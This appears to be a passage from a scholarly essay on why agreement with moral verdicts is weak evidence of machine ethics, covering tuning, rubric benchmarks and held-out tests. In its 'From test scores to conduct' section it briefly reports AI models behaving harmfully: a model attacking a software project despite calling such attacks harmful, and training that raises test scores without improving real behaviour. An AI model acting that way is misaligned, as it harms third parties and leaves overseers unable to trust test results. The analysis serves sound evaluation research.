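The last two rows of the table show what the method can establish when a program and people disagree. A program that follows double effect treats the push and the trapdoor alike, while people rate the push 0.8 points worse. Most philosophers deny that personal contact makes harm better or worse, so people are probably wrong here. A utilitarian program treats the trapdoor and the switch alike, while people again rate them 0.8 points apart. In this case people may be biased, or the program may be ignoring the difference between killing someone as a means and killing them as a side effect. To decide which, its designers need an argument about whether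 that difference matters.

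## What agreement with the verdicts shows about a system

Suppose a tester has somehow settled which verdicts are correct, and a system gives all of them. Its answers are evidence that it is good at ethics only to the extent that a system bad at ethics would probably have failed.

### Four questions and sixteen patterns

Suppose a tester turns each of the four cases into a yes-or-no question: whether to push the man off the bridge, whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whether people behind the veil would choose the society with the highest minimum income, and whether to plug into the experience machine. Only one of the 16 possible patterns of answers matches the key, so a program that tosses a coin for each question passes about 6% of the time. If 20 research groups each built such a program, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. Groups whose programs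 failed would have little reason to publish, so readers might see only the successes.

Designers can do much better than a coin flip. The earlier sections contained an adjustable number for each case: the utility of pushing, the weight *a* on the other player's payoff, the floor under incomes, and the weight *w* on contact with reality. Each number changes one answer and leaves the other three alone, so a program with all four can produce any of the 16 patterns and match any answer key. If philosophers changed their minds about the experience machine, the designer could lower *w* to pass the new test.

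Bayes' rule shows why such a pass is not evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the framework responds to what matters morally in these cases, and let *E* be the pass. Then

*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not *H* | *E*) = [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)].

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. Suppose the tester initially thinks *H* is 20% likely, which means odds of 1 to 4, and is sure that the framework will pass if *H* is true. What the pass adds depends on how the framework might have passed if *H* were false:

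| How the framework works if *H* is false | Chance of passing | Strength of evidence | Probability of *H* after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses a coin for every case | 1/16 | 16 | 80% |
| Its designer tuned two cases, and it tosses a coin for the others | 1/4 | 4 | 50% |
| It has learned the usual answers and gives all four 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Its designer tuned all four cases | 1 | 1 | 20% |

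In the last row, the system was certain to pass either way, so the tester learns nothing from the result. The tester learns little more in the row above, which applies to a language model whose training data included the famous verdicts.

A theory with nothing to adjust can get support from cases whose verdicts its designer already knew, because it would have failed if those verdicts had been different. If a framework passes after being tuned, this shows that its notation can express the verdicts, but it doesn't make the verdicts or the theory any more likely to be right. Not every notation can express them. HERA's equations and utilities, for instance, could not separate Switch from Foot's hospital gas case without an extra variable.

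### An ethics calculator and its weights

An "ethics calculator" described on the forum LessWrong shows how much a designer can leave adjustable. Its developer is building the program to keep a future AI system's decisions ethical. For each option, the program lists the ways it would create or destroy value, gives each a weight, and adds them up. "Value" here means roughly how positive people's experiences are overall, with large extra weights for rights violations. The list has 55 entries, including someone dying, damage to property, and words that needlessly hurt someone's reputation.

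The developer settled little beyond the general aim and the importance of rights before trying the cases. The developer chose the first weights by "feel", to match their own intuitions. *Update on developing an ethics calculator* explains that the equations and their parameters will be refined largely by running many situations and making sure that none produces a "crazy" recommendation. Even the treatment of inaction changed between versions. The program at first counted doing nothing as zero and measured everything else against it, but later gave inaction values of its own.

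The weight of a person's right to life shows how much room this leaves. The developer's provisional formula is

1,000,000 × (1 − *hc*) / (1 + 9,999*h*),

where *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how far they are to blame for being there. The weight is 1,000,000 for someone in no danger, and 100 for someone who will die without help through no fault of their own. The developer thinks that the bystander in Switch should not turn the trolley, and the formula supports this, because killing a person who was in no danger violates an enormously weighty right.

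But a worker standing on a railway track may already be in some danger. If the worker is blameless and *h* is 0.01 instead of 0, the weight falls to about 9,900. If *h* is 0.1, it falls to about 1,000. The developer has not yet worked out how to set *h*, so a guess can change the weight a thousandfold.

The developer is open about all this, and argues that assigning numbers and checking them over a broad range of scenarios is perhaps the most stringent test of consistency an ethical framework could face. The argument has some merit, since one set of weights has to handle every case. But how stringent the test is depends on how many cases there are for each weight. Suppose the program simply adds up weighted features and has 55 free weights. A designer can then reproduce any pattern of verdicts on 55 cases, provided the cases differ enough from each other. For larger sets, a result the engineer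 Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the share of possible patterns that some choice of weights can reproduce. It is half for 110 cases and only about one in 100,000 for 165 cases.

The calculator is less flexible than this in that nobody would give a death a positive weight, but its developer can also rewrite the equations, which adds flexibility. Still, it would be an achievement if one fixed set of weights gave sensible answers to several hundred varied cases. The developer had tried only a few cases when the first post appeared.

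A reader of that post suggested testing whether the calculator predicts the standard size of civil damages for various kinds of harm. This is a good idea because courts set those amounts independently of the calculator. The developer replied that they had looked only at criminal sentences so far and did not expect the first version to match civil damages particularly well. They thought it might be interesting to see whether the calculations could be modified to match. That would turn the test into more tuning, unless the developer used some of the damages to set the weights and kept the rest for testing.

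Agreement with the courts would also be only limited evidence that the calculator is right, because the two could agree by sharing a questionable assumption. Damages often include lost earnings, so they tend to be higher for a rich victim than a poor one, and the calculator likewise counts earning potential as part of the value of a life.

### Different theories, same answers

Even a framework with nothing left to tune can match the answer key without following the theory the tester has in mind. Philosophers have a general method, called consequentializing, for making a consequentialist theory give a rival theory's verdicts. As Douglas Portmore describes it, they take whatever makes an action wrong under the rival theory and count it as making the outcome worse. Anyone who aims for the best outcome will then do what the rival theory requires.

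A consequentialist program could imitate a rule against killing someone as a means by counting each death as a loss of 1 and adding a penalty *K* for such a killing. In Footbridge, pushing the man gives a loss of 1 + *K* and doing nothing gives a loss of 5, so the program does not push if *K* is above 4.

The penalty also has to depend on who does the killing. Suppose that pushing one man would stop two other people from each pushing someone off a bridge. The rule still forbids you to push. But if the penalty applies to killings by anyone, pushing scores 1 + *K* and refusing scores 2 + 2*K*, so the program, which picks the lower score, pushes. To copy the rule, it has to penalise only the killings it commits itself. Refusing then scores 2, and the program refuses if *K* is above 1.

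Some philosophers deny that this is still consequentialism, since it ranks the same outcomes differently for different people. They also object that it counts an outcome as worse only because someone did wrong in bringing it about. A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute. If one program checks a rule and the other subtracts penalties, the two can give identical verdicts, and the tester then can't tell from the verdicts which program produced them.

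The theories may still give different verdicts in cases that the tester didn't try. With *K* = 10, the program doesn't push one man to save five people, but does push him to save 12, because 11 is less than 12. A tester who always put five people on the track would mistake this program for one with an absolute ban on pushing.

The philosopher Campbell Brown has pointed out that consequentializing cannot copy a theory that sometimes counts every available option as wrong, because when there are only a few options, at least one must have the best outcome. Bonnemains and colleagues' version of double effect is such a theory, since it gave a machine on the footbridge no acceptable option. So a system's verdicts can sometimes rule out a theory, even though they cannot narrow the candidates to one.

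### Different motives, same answers

People can also agree on a verdict for very different reasons. Those with more psychopathic traits are more likely to approve of killing one person to save several, which a utilitarian would also approve of. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how psychologists separate the two motives by adding dilemmas in which the harm does not lead to a better result, such as killing someone to spare a few others a minor injury.

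One such method, called process dissociation, assumes that a person decides by the outcome with probability *U*. If they don't, they refuse to do harm with probability *D*. They will therefore refuse with probability (1 − *U*)*D* when the harm would save more people, and with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when it would not. Subtracting one from the other gives *U*, and *D* follows. Here are two imaginary people:

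| | Refuses when harm saves more people | Refuses when it does not | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 95% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Anna and Ben would score the same on a test made up of ordinary trolley cases, because both approve of half the sacrifices. But Anna is torn between avoiding harm and achieving the better outcome, while Ben answers almost at random. Studies that measured these two concerns separately found that people with more psychopathic traits had a weaker aversion to harm and, to a lesser degree, less concern for outcomes. People who cared deeply about being moral scored high on both measures. Most of these differences disappeared when researchers looked only at dilemmas where harm saves more people, which is the usual format in machine tests.

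Conway and Kahane also agree that we can infer little or nothing about someone's willingness to make sacrifices of their own from their willingness to push a man off a bridge. Utilitarians typically think that people in rich countries should give away much of their income to help strangers. A system that approves of pushing the man may not recommend such giving, so its verdict on Footbridge is poor evidence that it is utilitarian in general.

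### What small cases leave out

In all four thought experiments, someone has already listed the options and picked out the facts that matter. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, think that testers who ask a machine whether protecting someone's privacy is better than alerting others to that person's distress also need to know how the machine would work out that it faced this choice, perhaps using only a camera and a microphone. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that existing tests also do not adequately check whether a model recognises when it needs more information.

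The ethics calculator leaves nearly all of this work to other software. The developer writes its input files beforehand, and a reader complained that its variables had suggestive names but nothing to connect them to reality. The developer's list of what an AI system would have to supply includes estimates of people's self-esteem and models of all the known ways a human body can feel pain, lose function or die. Someone who fills in these values by hand for a trolley case has made most of the difficult judgements before the program starts.

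Small cases also hide the problem of scale. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with a salad bar. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good on its own takes one check per ingredient, but you might end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider every combination, and *n* ingredients have 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients, there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and considering them all at one a second would take about 34 years.

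Even on a fast computer, the time needed rises steeply as ingredients are added. At a billion combinations a second, 30 ingredients take about a second, 50 take 13 days and 60 take 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the time needed at one combination a second.) Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if the time grows faster, for instance by doubling with each extra item.

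In many moral decisions, as when a doctor chooses among 30 drugs, the options cannot be judged separately. Two drugs that each help on their own may be lethal together. A program that gives the patient every drug that is good on its own would get every single-drug test case right, and so would a program that checks every combination.

Stenseke argues that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, especially if the machine has to find the best answer. A consequentialist machine has to compare plans and work out what causes what in a changing world that it can only partly observe. A machine that follows rules has to reason about how general rules apply and what other people will do. A machine that learns virtue from examples may need far too many of them. For some of these problems, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however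 long it runs. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

That conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. Results of this kind mostly describe the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Many also depend on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. People face the same limits, and we don't expect them to be perfect either.

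Any system that handles large problems has to use shortcuts, and its behaviour depends on them as much as on the ethical theory it is meant to follow. A program can apply leximin perfectly to six people on two tracks, because it only has to compare two short lists. If a city used the same program to plan its emergency services, it could not compare every possible plan, and the rule it used to skip most of them would affect who got help. Success on the trolley case shows that the program compares the lists correctly, but it does not test the rule for skipping plans.

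### From test scores to conduct

A tester usually wants to know how a system will behave outside the test, but most tests of language models measure only judgements. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked to make pornographic images of someone's ex-partner. The chatbot could correctly classify the request as wrong and still produce the images.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence about whether test performance carries over. The researchers tried several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases resembling those in a behavioural test raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits. Training the model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to almost nothing, even though giving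 advice is quite a different task. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

These results show that practising on test cases can raise a system's score while changing little else in its behaviour. If someone trains a system on hundreds of trolley problems and then reports its score on trolley problems, the score may have risen in this way. The results come from one company's models, so they don't rule out that such practice sometimes improves behaviour elsewhere.

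*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, when asked separately, often said that attacking a software project would be harmful. But it also reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate in replays of the test.

### Cases held back from the designer

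The simplest way to prevent tuning is to have someone else write the cases and have the designer fix every weight before seeing them. A program that guessed at random would get 18 or more of 20 yes-or-no cases right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Anderson and Anderson's medical program came close to meeting these conditions when it learned from four cases and got the other 14 right, although its designers already knew those 14.

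*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, has 1,000 scenarios and reserves half of them for a private test set. A private test set becomes less useful as people use it. If a designer submits 50 versions of a system and keeps the one with the best score, they have used the score to tune the system, even without seeing any of the private scenarios.

If a system gets all 300 held-back cases right, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year could still make nearly 10,000 mistakes. The estimate does not apply to kinds of cases that the test set left out, and it counts only disagreements with the answer key as mistakes.

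### Minimal variations and the roadmap for moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) proposes a broader programme of tests. It distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It identifies three obstacles to testing for competence: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, many moral and non-moral features of a situation can affect what is right, and norms differ between cultures.

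UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the proposals with help from Joshua May, a philosopher there who co-authored the paper. To deal with imitation, testers would write questions that a model has not seen and that prevent it from guessing the answer people want. They would also repeat each question in different wordings and formats, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

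The other main proposal is to vary one feature of a case at a time. Some of the features should matter morally and others should not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is usually fine when it is part of a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could combine the two features into four questions:

| | On Monday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to hide an affair | Wrong | Wrong |
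| Lying to keep a party secret | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The tester should give credit only when a system answers all four questions correctly. A system that condemns every lie would score 50% if the tester marked each question separately, but zero if the tester marked them as a set. The set should also include versions with different labels, because Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options could by itself change a model's answers.

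A system that passes many such sets is responding to the features the tester varied. But, as with the consistency checks on people's intuitions, the tester had to decide which features matter. The system might also respond to the right feature for a silly reason, for instance by approving of anything that mentions a party. Further variations can rule out that explanation, but there will always be others that nobody has tested. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but says that future ones might, and that we therefore need tests for it.

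Cultural differences are harder to deal with. The paper suggests that we may need a global initiative to develop tests for different cultures. Such tests could show that a system knows what people in each place consider right, but they couldn't show what it should do when two users from different places disagree.

### Scoring the reasons

When people can't agree on a verdict, a tester can score the reasoning instead. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for this shift because existing tests focus on whether a model's judgements match people's. *MoReBench* attempts to score reasoning against written criteria. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each scenario. A criterion might require the response to mention a certain risk, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. Each has a weight from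 +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something that badly damages the response. A language model then checks which criteria each response meets.

The benchmark's designers also tested whether the criteria favour one side. For 30 of the scenarios, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that testers can tell good reasoning from bad without first deciding which conclusion is right.

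Scores of this kind depend heavily on how the criteria are written. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave language models the same task as the human experts, which was to write criteria for a case. They then measured how many of the experts' points appeared in the models' lists, and compared this with the models' scores for ordinary answers:

| Model | Criteria written by the model | Ordinary answers |
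|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that rubrics be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models are significantly better at moral reasoning than people had thought.

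Zhu and Lazar are probably right that the original scores were too low, but the first column of the table is weak support for this. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria, although its ordinary answers were much worse. The task may mostly measure whether a model can produce a long list of plausible considerations. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing criteria shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

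A system may also reach an answer in one way and then justify it with good reasons that played no part in reaching it, as people sometimes do. *MoReBench* scores a model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final response, to get closer to how the model reached its answer. For closed models, however, this reasoning tends to be a generated summary.

### The ethical Turing test

In the usual form of an ethical Turing test, judges read moral answers from a machine and from people without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if they cannot tell the answers apart. The test uses neither an answer key nor criteria. Dennis and colleagues list it among the ways researchers have tried to validate ethical machines.

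The result depends on the judges at least as much as on the machine, and judges can be impressed by an answer that is fluent but wrong. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* points out that ordinary people might treat language models as generally intelligent even though many scholars deny that they are. According to May, recent studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, including that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. He warns that moral expertise requires more than plausible-sounding advice.

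A machine could also fail the test because its answers are so much more careful than people's that the judges recognise them. Testers can fix this by asking the judges which answer is better instead of which one a machine wrote, but they would then be measuring the judges' moral opinions and any preference the judges have for good prose.

### Four things a benchmark should state

Dennis and colleagues set out four challenges for anyone who designs an ethical benchmark. They can be read as questions that the designer should answer before publishing a score:

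1. What ability does the benchmark measure? A system can judge an option, compare several options, or choose one.
2. How will people use the output? The system may act on its own decision or advise a person who decides.
3. Which morally important features should the system take into account, and does it have to explain how it traded them off?
4. What counts as a correct answer when people and cultures disagree?

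The example of Hal and Carla shows why it matters how a program's output is used. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He could break into Carla's house and take some of hers. A program's verdict that he may do so is advice to a person, who can still think it over. It doesn't follow that a robot may break into the house on Hal's behalf, because the right action for a person can be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. If a benchmark mixes questions about what a person may do with questions about what a machine may do, its score is hard to apply to either.

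For the last question, they suggest that a benchmark should accept a range of answers and perhaps also assess the system's reasons. In Switch, for example, a tester could accept either verdict from a system that explains it coherently, but reject a system that prefers the larger number of deaths for no reason. Someone still has to decide how wide the range is. A benchmark with too narrow a range penalises reasonable disagreement, while one with too wide a range passes almost every system, so its score is no more informative than the tuned passes at the start of this section.

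Answering all four questions would make a score much easier to interpret, but a system with poor values could still score highly. Companies also keep updating language models, so the same model name can refer to systems that behave differently a few weeks apart. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings of every test, saving the outputs, and repeating the test later to measure how much the answers have changed.
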